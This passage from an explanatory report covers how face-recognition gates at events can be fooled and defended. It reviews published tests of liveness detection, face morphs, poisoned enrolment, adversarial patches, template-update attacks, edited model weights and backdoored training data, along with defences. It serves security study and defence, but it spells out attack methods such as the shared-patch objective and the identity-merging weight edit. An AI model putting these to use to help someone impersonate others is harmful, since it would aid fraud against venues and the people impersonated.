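Cropping the images increased the errors of every algorithm, in some cases considerably. Many had apparently relied partly on the visible edge of the paper or tablet, or on the hands holding it. A gate that crops the picture to the face before running PAD removes this evidence.

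No algorithm was best against every type of attack. One from the company ID R&D caught every uncropped photograph and screen but missed 42% of the type 7 attacks. One from Cyberlink was the best against types 4 and 7 but was not in the top ten for photographs and screens. A buyer who looked only at the photograph results could choose software with a serious weakness elsewhere. Ngan and colleagues found that adding together the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm against every kind of impersonation artefact. An event operator could do this without asking anything more of visitors, but would have to pay for four products.

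Operators can catch more attacks by accepting more false alarms. To miss only 1% of type 4 attacks, the best algorithm would have had to flag 20% of genuine images. Ngan and colleagues expect automatic border gates to use settings that limit false alarms, because most travellers are genuine and each false alarm takes up staff time. The same reasoning applies to stadiums, so the error rates in the table are more relevant there than rates at stricter settings.

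Some algorithms performed better on video than on still images. In a comparison using 79 impersonation attacks, one algorithm missed 9% in still images (about seven attacks) and 3% in videos (about two). But the videos typically lasted 25 seconds, far longer than a visitor spends in a walk-through lane.

The people in NIST's images faced a fixed camera with a neutral expression, which made the test easier than a gate. It may have been harder in another way, because a gate can also use depth and infrared sensors. The algorithms date from early 2023, and better ones probably exist now. These are apparently still NIST's latest PAD results, because PAD is not among the face evaluations it lists as accepting repeat submissions.

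### Homeland Security's fast lanes and slow phones

The US Department of Homeland Security has run two relevant series of tests. One resembles an event entrance because volunteers pass through quickly and no staff operate the equipment. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* reports that 601 people took part that year, with a target of under five seconds per person. On average, the 50 combinations of camera system and matcher correctly identified 95% of people without face coverings and 86% of people wearing masks for health reasons.

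The 2022 round added tests of people walking in groups. *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*, from SecurityInfoWatch, reports that the best combination of camera and matching algorithm identified 97% of people in groups of two or four, in under two seconds each. Most errors came from the camera. Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023) adds that only nine of 40 combinations identified at least 95% of people in every skin-tone group. These figures are useful for planning queues, but they cover genuine users, not people holding up photographs.

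The department's other series tests remote identity checks, in which people photograph themselves with a phone. The latest round, in 2025, involved 645 volunteers and three phone models. Paravision (2026), a supplier, describes three classes of attack. Class A covers printouts and screens, class B covers masks and cut-out photographs, and class C covers more costly methods.

Only two of the 18 systems met all the department's minimum requirements. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active systems, which prompt the user, met the requirement for missed attacks. Of the 12 passive systems, which don't use prompts, only Paravision's met it.

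| System | Missed attacks (APCER) | False alarms (BPCER) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |

Paravision says the next-best passive system missed about eight times as many attacks as its own, which would be about 14% of attacks. A venue therefore can't assume that a typical passive product performs as well as the leader.

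At 23 seconds per person, a lane with prompts would admit 2.6 people a minute. Filling the stand in Medellín at 111 people a minute would take 43 such lanes. Even Paravision's 2.3 seconds is a noticeable wait for someone who expects to keep walking, although a gate might run the analysis while the visitor approaches.

The company Aware entered both an active and a passive system. According to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*, the active system blocked every class A and B attack, and the passive system blocked every class C attack. The passive system still exceeded the overall limit for missed attacks, so it must have missed some of the cheaper class A or B artefacts. A system that stops expensive disguises may therefore still miss a printout or a simple mask.

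### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 30107-3 explains how to measure PAD errors but sets no pass mark. Laboratories and industry bodies have therefore created their own levels, which buyers often see in advertisements.

iBeta, a laboratory in Colorado, offers three. Biometric Update's *RealSense, Unikrew, Pixel confirmed to iBeta biometric PAD Level 2* describes Level 2 as a test lasting six to eight weeks with five kinds of artefact, each costing up to $300. For Level 3, iBeta relaxes the limits on time and money, uses custom-made realistic masks and adjusts the lighting to suit each attack. Companies may retry after a failure, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article, so a pass doesn't necessarily mean that the product passed first time. In the same article, an iBeta manager suggests that Level 3 may matter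 less for office access than for financial services.

In March 2026 iBeta (2026) announced that Incode Technologies was the first company to pass Level 3 on both Android and iOS. Mobile ID World's *Incode Says Deepsight Cleared iBeta’s Toughest PAD Test on iOS and Android* reports no errors in 900 attacks. If the attacks were independent, this would give 95% confidence that the true miss rate for similar attacks was below about 0.33%. But repeated attempts with the same mask are not independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 900 independent attacks would provide.

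The FIDO Alliance's certificates are more informative about impostors because they include the IAPAR. The Alliance's laboratories test the camera, the PAD and the matcher together, using 15 people and 14 kinds of artefact. For login products, it allows an IAPAR of up to 15% at its lower levels and 7% at its higher ones. For remote identity checks, the limits are 7% for any one kind of artefact and 4% across all of them. A product can hold a certificate even if one kind of artefact succeeds about once in 15 attempts.

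Individual products may do much better. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists iProov's Dynamic Liveness with an IAPAR of 0.00%. The entry applies to version 9.0.3 and expires in January 2028. A stadium relying on such a result should check which version it is running and ask for the IAPAR as well as the level.

### Why the result doesn't travel to an outdoor camera

A certificate applies to a particular combination of equipment and software. For example, iBeta (2025) tested version 2.5.3 of Iris ID's PAD software on one model of the company's own device, through a demonstration application on a Windows PC. The FIDO Alliance requires suppliers to describe a product's operating environment. If a supplier allows a protective cover over the camera, the laboratory must make sure the cover does no harm. A stadium might easily add such a cover to keep out rain.

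BixeLab, another test laboratory, warns that people often compare or summarise PAD results without considering the conditions that produced them. According to Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation*, the laboratory advises reading each result alongside the artefacts, the procedure and the implementation tested.

Distance alone can remove the detail that PAD relies on. A face that is 600 pixels wide in a picture taken from 40 centimetres is only 80 pixels wide when the same camera is three metres away, and the dots of a print or the ripples of a screen may no longer be visible. A longer lens restores some detail, but a walking visitor may still be blurred or out of focus.

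There is good experimental evidence that lighting and procedure matter. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems with 634 volunteers and three phone models. The suppliers had aimed for 1% false alarms. The researchers used the worst result among the three phones and counted how many systems stayed below 3%:

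| Conditions | Systems below 3% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 7 of 9 |
| Similar brightness, with an app taking the picture automatically | 4 of 9 |
| Low light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 1 of 9 |

One system raised no false alarms in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of real people on an iPhone and 4% on a Samsung phone. In an earlier Homeland Security test, ID R&D's software missed no attacks and met the false alarm limit on both Android phones but not on the iPhone, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. Error rates can differ this much between two good phones, so they could change even more with a distant outdoor camera.

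The statistical model Howard and colleagues fitted to their data predicts that a typical system's false alarms would rise from 1.4% in office light to 5.4% in low light. At a match with the average Brazilian attendance, the number of fans wrongly flagged would rise from about 360 to about 1,390. The experiment included no attacks, so it didn't measure how many more photographs would get through in low light. But Howard and colleagues warn that operators may respond to false alarms by loosening the settings, which lets more attacks through even in good light.

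A venue can test its own gates by having volunteers present photographs and masks to them in daylight and after dark. If 300 independent attempts with one kind of photograph or mask all failed, the venue could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar attempts would succeed. Testing on this scale is a modest amount of work compared with installing the gates.

### Artefacts that nobody has tested

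A PAD network learns to distinguish real faces from the fakes in its training data. A fake made with a new material or method may lack the features the network uses to detect those earlier fakes. A good result against photographs, screens and familiar masks is therefore weak evidence that the network will detect a new kind of artefact, even if the laboratory made many attempts.

NIST tried to reduce this problem by keeping its artefacts secret, so that developers couldn't tune their algorithms to the test. But all the artefacts were already publicly documented, so developers could in principle have prepared for them. The best algorithm still missed 13% of type 4 attacks, which suggests that an undocumented artefact might do at least as well, though it might also be easy to detect.

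Attackers can optimise a disguise to fool presentation attack detection (PAD) as well as the face matcher. PAD at the gate also does not detect a manipulated selfie that someone enrolled earlier, because the person who arrives may be showing the camera their own live face.

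## Experiments on tampering with enrolment, training data and model weights

An attacker who tampers with the enrolled templates or the network before an event can sometimes get in without a disguise. Other attacks of this kind need a trigger, such as glasses or a smile, that the altered system responds to.

The experiments assume very different kinds of access. Many event organisers buy a finished matcher and collect the faces themselves, usually through an app or a website. The table ranks the attacks for such an organiser from most to least plausible. The ranking is a judgement based on the access each attack needs, because there appear to be no public counts of such attacks at events.

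| Attack | Access needed | What the impostor shows at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| False or blended enrolment photograph | An account, and a way to submit a chosen picture | Their own face |
| Enrolment with a trigger | An account holder who enrols in disguise | The same trigger |
| Gradual corruption of a template | A gate that updates templates by itself, and repeated acceptance as the victim | A disguise at first, later their own face |
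| Edited weights | The model file, at the supplier or on the operator's server | Their own face |
| Poisoned training data | The supplier's training data or process, before the sale | Usually a trigger |

### One photograph that matches two people

A morph is a photograph that blends the faces of two or more people. If an organiser enrols a morph, the matcher may accept each of those people against the same record.

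In the toy example from the first section, Ana's template is (2, 1, 2) and the first stranger's is (2, −2, 1). They score 0.44 against each other, an angle of 64 degrees. A blend with a template halfway between them would be 32 degrees from each and score 0.85 against both, so both people would pass a threshold of 0.72. With 512 numbers, the templates of unrelated people are usually almost at right angles. A halfway template then scores about 0.71 against each, just short of 0.72 but far above the threshold of 0.35 that some systems use. Real software blends pixels instead of templates, so actual scores vary.

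Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022) made 40,799 morphs for NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A*. Each combined photos of two people of the same sex and birthplace whose ages differed by at most a year. About 52% of the morphs matched both people on every matcher the researchers tried, at a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000. More accurate matchers tended to be more vulnerable, because a matcher that recognises someone despite ageing or bad light has to tolerate differences, including those between a morph and each person in it.

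Reports differ on whether face recognition systems are getting better at resisting morphs. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Ngan told a workshop in May 2026 that leading developers' miss rates had fallen markedly in seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had improved little if at all. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* describes early research by Annalisa Franco that suggests systems are improving. Franco uses a newer measure, which counts how many recognition attempts and how many systems a morph fools, so the two findings may not conflict. Neither finding gives an organiser a reason to rely on the matcher alone.

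If a gate admits each identity once per match, a morph lets two people take turns using a season ticket but not attend the same match. This would suit two friends sharing the ticket, but it is less useful to a tout, who would have to know the buyer's face before enrolling.

### How well software detects morphs

A single-image detector looks for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or unnatural edges around the iris and nostrils. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with a second picture known to be genuine.

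In August 2025 NIST reported that the best single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs while flagging 1% of genuine photographs, if their developers had trained them on morphs from the same software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the detection rate could fall well below 40%, so an attacker can adapt by switching programs. The best differential detectors caught 72% to 90% across different kinds of software. They are harder to evade this way because they detect mismatched identities instead of marks left by the software.

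This is a large improvement on 2020, when *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, by Ngan, Grother and colleagues, found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at the same false alarm rate. The evaluation continues, and NIST last added a new algorithm to its *FATE MORPH* page in January 2026. In her May 2026 talk, Ngan gave the example of a leading differential detector that catches about 72% of morphs with one false alarm per 100 genuine photographs.

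An organiser that collects selfies usually has no trusted second picture at enrolment, but gets one when the fan first walks through the gate. A differential detector could compare the two. Suppose 20 people at a match with the average Brazilian attendance of 25,774 used morphs. The detector in Ngan's example would flag about 14 of them, along with 258 genuine fans, so only one alarm in 19 would be correct. Stopping everyone it flagged would be impractical. Ngan suggested running such detectors in the background and investigating the flagged cases afterwards, which would suit a club whose members return every fortnight. Detectors would probably perform worse on pictures from an outdoor gate than on those in NIST's tests.

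### Searching the list at enrolment

An organiser can also search each new photograph against everyone already enrolled. A genuine renewal photograph should score very high against the applicant's earlier pictures, while a morph scores high but somewhat lower, sometimes against two different people. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka trained a small neural network to recognise this pattern from the two highest scores, using galleries of 1.6 million people.

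| Earlier photographs in the database | Morphs caught at 0.1% false alarms | Morphs caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Several of the applicant | 83% | 98% |
| One each of the applicant and the other person | 74% | 92% |
| One, of the applicant only | 65% | 77% |
| None of the applicant | 0.2% at best | Not given |

A season-ticket holder who sends a new picture resembles the cases in the first three rows. A first-time buyer falls in the last row, where the method is practically useless. The photographs were also immigration-office portraits, which are much more uniform than selfies.

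Duplicate search can also find one face enrolled under two names. Checking a list of 50,000 people against itself takes about 1.25 billion comparisons, which would produce about 1,250 false duplicates at an FMR of one in a million, or about 25 at 2 in 100 million. Relatives add to the false duplicates. NIST slides that ID4Africa published in 2025 show two leading algorithms matching a pair of twins, and also a pair of sisters, at thresholds where fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people should match. Staff therefore need a way to clear flagged applicants, such as checking an identity document.

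### False pictures in remote enrolment

If the organiser accepts any uploaded picture, someone enrolling from home can submit a photograph of the person who will actually attend, with no need for a morph. If the app insists on a live selfie, an attacker can hold a picture up to the phone or feed the app a file in place of the camera's signal (an injection attack). Presentation attack detection (PAD) may miss an injected file, so the app must separately check that the picture came from its own camera.

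An attacker may also interfere with somebody else's enrolment. In *A New Facial Authentication Pitfall and Remedy in Web Services* (2021), Cole, Newman and Lin considered an attacker who intercepts a user's connection to a website and adds a few pictures to those the user submits. Four or five photographs of the attacker mixed with four or five of the user were enough to make the system accept both people, without reducing its overall accuracy. The user notices nothing because the system still accepts their face. The researchers trained a neural network to distinguish mixed records from ordinary ones, and it was more than 90% accurate.

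That experiment trained a classifier on the submitted photographs. A simpler defence is available if the gate uses an already trained face matcher, which can compare the photographs with one another and reject a set that seems to show two people. This would not help if the attacker replaced every photograph, or if the app asked for only one.

Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, regard keeping bad pictures out of the system as one of the most effective defences. They place the most trust in having a trained attendant watch the picture being taken, and less in unattended photo booths and secure phone apps that detect both injection and presentation attacks. They are advising passport offices and border agencies, and they give no measured success rate for supervised capture. Their reasoning is still strong, because the applicant never handles the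 image file. The attendant must also check the applicant's identity, or a stranger could enrol their own face under another person's name.

Supervising every enrolment would take 833 hours of staff time for 50,000 people at one minute each. Ngan and Grother describe a cheaper arrangement, in which software screens remote applications and sends suspicious ones to a staffed office. A club could use its ticket office for this, or retake each new member's picture on their first visit. Stricter screening would send more honest fans to the ticket office.

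### A disguise that turns one record into a shared key

In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied an attack in which a cooperating account holder enrols while wearing a printed patch over part of the face. Other people who wear the same patch may then match that record, even if the patch's designers have never seen them. The attackers need no access to the network or its training data.

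The attack works because networks use a small part of the face to tell people apart. If the same patch covers that part in both pictures, the network is largely comparing the patch with itself. The designers look for the pattern p that maximises the average of

S(f(x_i ⊕ p), f(x_v ⊕ p))

over a set of sample faces x_i, where x_v is the account holder's face and ⊕ means adding the patch. An ordinary adversarial disguise has to bring the attacker's template close to f(x_v), the target's uncovered face. Here the patch also changes the enrolled template, which makes the task much easier. In one test on a network the designers hadn't used, the shared patch succeeded in 97.78% of cases and an ordinary adversarial patch in 0.2%.

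The physical tests were smaller. Five volunteers wore patches made for five account holders, which gave 25 pairs. When the account holders enrolled in front of a camera, the success rate on five commercial matching services ranged from 2 pairs in 25 to 24 in 25. Three access-control devices with liveness detection accepted 5, 13 and 25 of the pairs, with up to three attempts each. (The paper prints the middle result as 42%, but 13 of 25 is 52%.)

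When the volunteers also wore face masks, all three devices accepted all 25 pairs. A mask hides more of the features that distinguish people, but that alone can't explain the result, because each success required the device to match the wearer to the right one of the five account holders. Operators should therefore ask visitors to remove masks, as Chen and colleagues recommend. Five patches are too few to estimate well how often a new one would work, but the tests show that the attack can succeed on finished products with PAD switched on.

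Chen and colleagues tried to make a network more resistant by training it to separate faces that shared a disturbance. The similarity scores fell at first, but the network's ordinary accuracy then dropped rapidly, and the scores rose again because it could no longer tell people apart. Inspecting enrolment pictures looks more promising. The patch is visible in the account holder's photograph, so an attendant could refuse the picture. Automatic detection is harder because the researchers designed the patches to blend with the face and avoid triggering liveness detectors. Most of the face recognition users they surveyed said that nobody had supervised their enrolment.

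At a stadium, someone wearing the patch would also have to get past an attendant. A gate that admits each identity once would let in only one wearer per event. Staff who can add names to a list could profit more simply by selling genuine places on it.

### Templates that learn from each visit

Some systems add recent pictures to a user's record to keep up with ageing, beards and changes of lighting. *Biometric Backdoors*, by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, showed how an attacker with one photograph of the victim can exploit these updates. The attacker wears glasses with a pattern computed so that the system barely accepts the attacker's picture as the victim. The system then adds that picture to the victim's record, which moves the record slightly towards the attacker. After several repetitions, the attacker can match without the glasses.

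Suppose that a record contains ten samples at position 0 on a line, that the attacker's plain face is at position 1, and that the matcher accepts anything within 0.6 of the record's average. The attacker's first picture can be at 0.6, which moves the average to 0.6/11, or 0.055. The next can be at 0.655. In general, the k-th picture moves the average by

0.6 / (10 + k)

After ten pictures the average has reached 0.401, which puts the attacker's plain face 0.599 away, just close enough to pass. If the matcher compared a visitor with the closest stored sample instead of the average, one picture would be enough, because the plain face is 0.4 from the sample at 0.6.

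Lovisotto and colleagues found the same difference in an experiment with 1,000 attacker-victim pairs and three networks. They used image files with the glasses drawn on. An attack counted as successful if the system accepted at least half of the attacker's pictures without glasses.

| What the matcher compares the visitor with | After 1 added picture | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the stored samples | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
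| The closest stored sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

The victims could still use the system normally. These figures assume the attacker has the network the system uses. When the attacker had to work on a different network, success after ten attempts fell to between 5% and 30%. The thresholds were also loose enough that between 0.9% and 3% of undisguised strangers would have matched. A stricter threshold would force the attacker to take smaller steps.

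The proposed defence detects attacks from the direction of the updates. Pictures of a genuine user scatter around the average, whereas the attacker's all lie in the direction of the attacker's face. The system computes the direction from the average to each new picture and rejects updates when two consecutive directions are too similar. This detected more than 99% of attacks by the time the second picture was added. The system also rejected about 5% to 8% of genuine updates overall. The rate rose to 11% to 15% when users wore glasses, because glasses also shift the template in a consistent direction.

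An attacker who knew the rule might vary the direction, though progress would be slower. A system that compares visitors with the closest stored sample may already be vulnerable after one picture, before there are two directions to compare.

Event organisers can avoid the problem by requiring a staff check before every template update. The attack is also less useful at an event than on a phone, because the attacker must already pass as the victim before the system updates the template. The attack lets someone who has repeatedly entered in disguise keep entering without it.

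Apple's Face ID can learn from a rejected picture if the user promptly enters the right passcode. Operators should rule out a gate that learns in the same way from visitors whom attendants admit by hand, because it would store whichever face was in front of the camera, and an impostor wouldn't need glasses.

### Merging two people inside the network

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, changed a trained network so that it recognises two chosen people as the same person. The attacker needs an editable copy of the model and photographs of the two people, but does not need the whitelist, the training data or a disguise.

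The edit deletes one direction from template space. If u and v are the two people's average templates, scaled to the same length, and d = u − v, each template t becomes

P(t) = t − ((t · d) / (d · d)) d

For Ana and the first stranger, d is (2, 1, 2) − (2, −2, 1), or (0, 3, 1). Deleting this direction changes both templates to (2, −0.5, 1.5), so their score rises from 0.44 to 1. Deleting one of three directions would also make the system confuse many other people with one another, but deleting one of 512 hardly affects them. An attacker can fold the calculation into the network's last layer, so the altered model has the same structure as the original.

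The researchers tested the edit on FaceNet with four combinations of training and test data. Depending on the combination, photographs of the two merged people matched in an average of 67.52% to 94.82% of comparisons, and accuracy for everyone else fell by at most 0.19 percentage points. The merged people do not need to look alike. Pictures of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson matched 98.47% of the time, although an attendant comparing them would see that they show different people.

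Success rates were lowest on the test set that led to a stricter threshold. Even on that set, the network made errors on about 7% of pairs, so the threshold was far looser than a gate with a long whitelist would need. The success rate could be much lower at a false match rate of one in a million.

An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the edit unless it includes both people. Zehavi and colleagues therefore examined the last layer's weights. Templates from a normally trained layer can vary in all 512 directions, but those from the edited layer can vary in only 511, so counting the directions (the rank of the weight matrix) reveals the edit. The researchers then designed a variant that restores the count without restoring the information that separates the two people. A low count is therefore good evidence of tampering, but a model with a full count may still have been edited.

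An intruder who could already write to the operator's server would usually do better to add their own face to the whitelist than to edit the model. Editing the model makes more sense for someone who can access it before it reaches the operator. Zehavi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could publish an altered copy of a public model and present it as a version adapted to a particular task. A supplier who built a product on that copy would pass the change on to every customer.

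### Poisoned training data

Training-data attacks are older. Zehavi and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Xinyun Chen and others for attacks triggered by accessories, and Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020), in *FaceHack*, mention a particular pair of black-rimmed spectacles among the early triggers. The attacker adds pictures that contain the trigger to the training set and gives them all the target's label. Training then minimises

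Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + Σ ℓ(f(x′), y_t)

where the first sum covers ordinary pictures x with their correct labels y, and the second covers the poisoned pictures x′ with the target label y_t. The network learns to recognise people normally and to output the target whenever the trigger appears. A buyer who tests it on ordinary pictures sees nothing wrong.

Later triggers are harder to forbid. Sarkar and colleagues used natural expressions, including a smile and raised eyebrows, because an officer can ask travellers to take off their glasses but can't easily control their expressions. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes attacks that use subtle make-up.

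Most of these experiments concern closed-set classifiers. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) studies poisoned open-set matchers, the kind that gates use. In its illustration, two photographs match if the distance between their templates is below 0.25. Adding the trigger to Bruce Lee's picture reduces its distance from Rowan Atkinson's from 1.32 to 0.19. Across many poisoned FaceNet models, a large checkerboard pattern worked 98.74% of the time. A small square worked 39.35% of the time on average, but the rate varied enormously between models. The models' accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from about 86% to 84%. The patterns were digital, so these rates don't show how well a worn trigger would work.

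The attackers in that experiment chose their victim before training the network. A supplier trains its matcher long before most people buy tickets, so an attacker can hardly prepare a backdoor for an arbitrary fan. A celebrity or official who regularly appears on VIP lists is a more plausible victim.

PAD software also learns from data, and *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) warns that poisoning that data could make the software accept a fake face. The paper describes research on this threat as notably limited.

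### Testing a matcher for a backdoor

Neural Cleanse is a well-known test for closed-set classifiers. It assumes that a backdoor provides a short cut to one label. For each label y_t, a computer looks for a pattern p and a mask m that minimise

Σ ℓ(f((1 − m)x + mp), y_t) + λ|m|

The mask determines which pixels the pattern replaces, |m| is its size and λ sets how strongly the search penalises large masks. The first term is low when the pattern makes the model classify all the test pictures as y_t. This usually requires a large change for an ordinary label, because the pattern has to work on many different faces, but something close to the trigger is enough for a backdoored label. The test then compares the mask sizes and flags any label whose mask is exceptionally small. If nine labels needed about 900 pixels each and the tenth needed 60, the tenth would be suspect.

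An attacker can adapt by using a large trigger. Sarkar and colleagues note that the largest trigger Neural Cleanse had detected covered 39% of a simple greyscale image. They also report that smiles and photo filters, which change most of the face, evaded several leading defences when used as triggers.

*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a method for finding triggers that are natural objects, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, in a compromised network. The correct trigger was among the method's top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search of objects. That could help an investigator, but the method misses about a quarter of triggers, so it can't be used to certify that a product is free of backdoors.

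An open-set matcher has no fixed set of labels to search. An operator could treat each enrolled person as a label, but a list of 50,000 people would require 50,000 searches, repeated whenever the list changed. The searches would also miss a network altered to treat two people as the same person, because that change involves no trigger.

Unnervik and colleagues instead compare the templates of two separately trained networks. The same face produces different numbers in each, so the method first learns a translation from one template space to the other:

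e′ = We + c

Here e is the first network's template, and W and c are a table and a list of numbers that make e′ as similar as possible to the second network's template. Fitting them requires only unlabelled faces, and the researchers used part of a public collection of about 70,000. At the gate, both networks process the visitor's picture, and the system computes the cosine similarity between e′ and the second template, which should be high for an ordinary visitor. If the visitor shows a trigger that only one network responds to, one template indicates the impostor and the other the victim, so the similarity falls and the system can reject the match.

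The operator doesn't have to know which network is compromised. The method can work even if both contain backdoors, as long as the backdoors differ, so an adaptive attacker would have to plant the same one in both. The drawbacks are the cost of a second network and probably some false alarms when a poor picture makes two networks without backdoors disagree.

The comparison could miss merged people. Deleting a direction and translating between the networks are both linear operations, so if the altered network is the second of the pair, W can learn to delete the same direction, and the two networks' outputs will agree for the merged people. If the altered network is the first, W can't restore the deleted direction, so the similarity should fall. This follows from the algebra and is not a test result, but it is a reason to run the comparison in both orders. A simpler precaution is to open the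 gate only if both networks independently accept the visitor, although this would also increase wrong refusals.

*From Detection to Correction* criticises two ways of repairing a backdoored network, retraining it and removing suspect neurons, as reactive and computationally demanding, especially for large face recognition systems. An event organiser who found a backdoor would probably replace the model instead.

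Buyers can also check where a model came from. Unnervik and colleagues list several ways a backdoor can get into a model, including outsourced computing, third-party data or pretrained models, and a malicious member of the development team. They note that a backdoor may survive later fine-tuning. An organiser can therefore ask the supplier which public models and datasets the product is based on, and who could alter it.

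The supplier can sign the finished model file and publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. Before each event, the organiser computes the hash of the installed file and compares it with the published one. This would detect weights edited after signing, including the version that passes the rank test. It can't detect poisoned training data or an edit made before signing, because the supplier would have signed the compromised model.

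## Experiments on defending the matcher against targeted attacks

A disguised stranger may fool a matcher that nobody has tampered with. Engineers can train the network on disguised faces, clean each picture before matching it, look for signs of alteration or require two networks to agree. For some networks, they can prove that no change below a certain size will produce a match. These defences work on the picture, so unlike PAD sensors they need no new equipment at the gate. Several did well in their first tests but failed against attackers who knew how the defences worked.

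### What an undefended matcher already resists

FACESEC, a testing framework, measures how well ordinary matchers resist impersonation without any added defence. Tong and colleagues altered image files in four ways: with faint noise over the whole picture, or with larger changes confined to glasses frames, to stickers on the cheeks and forehead, or to a coarse coloured grid on a face mask. In the closed-set test, each network could recognise 100 people, and each person was assigned one other person to impersonate. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among five networks.

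| What the attacker knew | Faint noise | Glasses frames | Stickers | Face masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the network's design nor its training data | 11–23% | 0–2% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| The training data | 15–32% | 0–2% | 0% | 0–1% |
| The design | 35–100% | 3–28% | 0–21% | 1–26% |
| Both | 87–100% | 58–99% | 50–100% | 60–100% |

When attackers didn't know the network's design, visible disguises worked at most twice in 100 attempts. Knowing the design helped mainly against FaceNet, and on the other four networks no visible disguise succeeded more than 5% of the time. Attackers who knew everything about the network succeeded at least half the time. A defence test is therefore hard to interpret unless it states which network the attacker used, because a disguise computed on the wrong network usually fails even without a defence.

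Open-set matchers gave similar results. At a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000, visible disguises computed on a different network mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. Faint noise transferred better, but *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) explains that it needs precise control of the input, which physical objects don't always allow. It is therefore mainly useful to someone who can inject an image file behind the camera.

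These figures give operators a reason to keep their network's design secret. But secrecy helps less if the supplier has adapted a well-known public network, since an attacker can guess the design.

### Training on disguised faces

Adversarial training exposes the network to attacks while it is still learning. For a matcher that computes templates, the objective can take this form:

min_θ { E[ max_δ (1 − S(f_θ(x + Mδ), b)) ] + E[ max_δ max(0, S(f_θ(x + Mδ), b_j) − m) ] }

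Here θ is the network's parameters, E is an average over the training pictures, and δ is a change from the permitted set Δ. In the first term, b is the template of the person in picture x, and the inner maximum finds the change that lowers their score most. In the second, b_j is another person's template, and the inner maximum finds the change that brings the picture closest to that person. The penalty starts once the score passes m, a limit below the gate's threshold. Training alternates between attacking the current network and adjusting θ to reduce the attacks' effect.

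If the second term uses one b_j per picture, the network learns to resist impersonation of a chosen person. To train it against break-ins, the engineer would instead use the highest score among all the other people in the training set.

The result depends heavily on Δ, the set of changes the attack may make during training. Engineers usually let the attack change every pixel slightly, for example by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Glasses frames leave most of the picture untouched but can change the remaining pixels by up to 255. Such changes are far outside Δ, so the network has not been trained to resist anything like them.

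Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested a closed-set network trained to recognise ten celebrities. The original network recognised 98.94% of ordinary pictures. Of the versions given noise training, the one that best resisted adversarial eyeglass frames still classified fewer than 40% of pictures correctly under strong attacks, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell below 70%.

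Noise training did protect against noise attacks. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 8, one noise-trained network recognised 73.62% of pictures, while the original network recognised none. Noise training therefore failed against frames because it used the wrong kind of attack.

Wu and colleagues then trained the network on pictures with a rectangle covering about 10% of each. For each picture, a program slid a grey rectangle around to find the most damaging position, then filled it with the most damaging pattern it could compute. The resulting network resisted glasses frames far better, although it had never trained on them. Tong and colleagues put the improvement at 80%. The network also remained highly robust to patches covering 20% of the picture.

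Occlusion training adds no delay at the gate, because the extra computing happens beforehand. It may reduce accuracy somewhat, as it did on a traffic-sign task, where accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from about 99% to 95%.

The evidence for event gates is indirect. The attacks were on image files and counted as successful if they caused any error. Preventing every error in a closed set of ten people also prevents one listed person from passing as another, but the experiment included no strangers.

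Occlusion training also protects less well against disguises that don't resemble the rectangles used in training. When Tong and colleagues applied it to five networks, coloured face masks still caused errors more than 70% of the time on four of them. On the fifth, FaceNet, the training cut the masks' success rate from 100% to 24% but was considerably less effective against frames and stickers. Even if visitors have to remove masks, an operator should test the remaining disguises on the network it uses.

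### Cleaning the picture before matching

Purification tries to remove an attack from the picture before the matcher computes a template. Simple methods compress or smooth the image. Others rebuild it from patterns that occur in ordinary faces:

x ≈ x̄ + α₁e₁ + … + αₙeₙ, where αᵢ = eᵢ · (x − x̄)

Here x̄ is the average face, each eᵢ is a pattern of differences from it, and αᵢ measures how strongly that pattern appears in the picture. Rebuilding the face from n patterns discards whatever they can't represent, which ideally includes most of the attack. Keeping fewer patterns removes more of the attack but also more of the detail that identifies the person.

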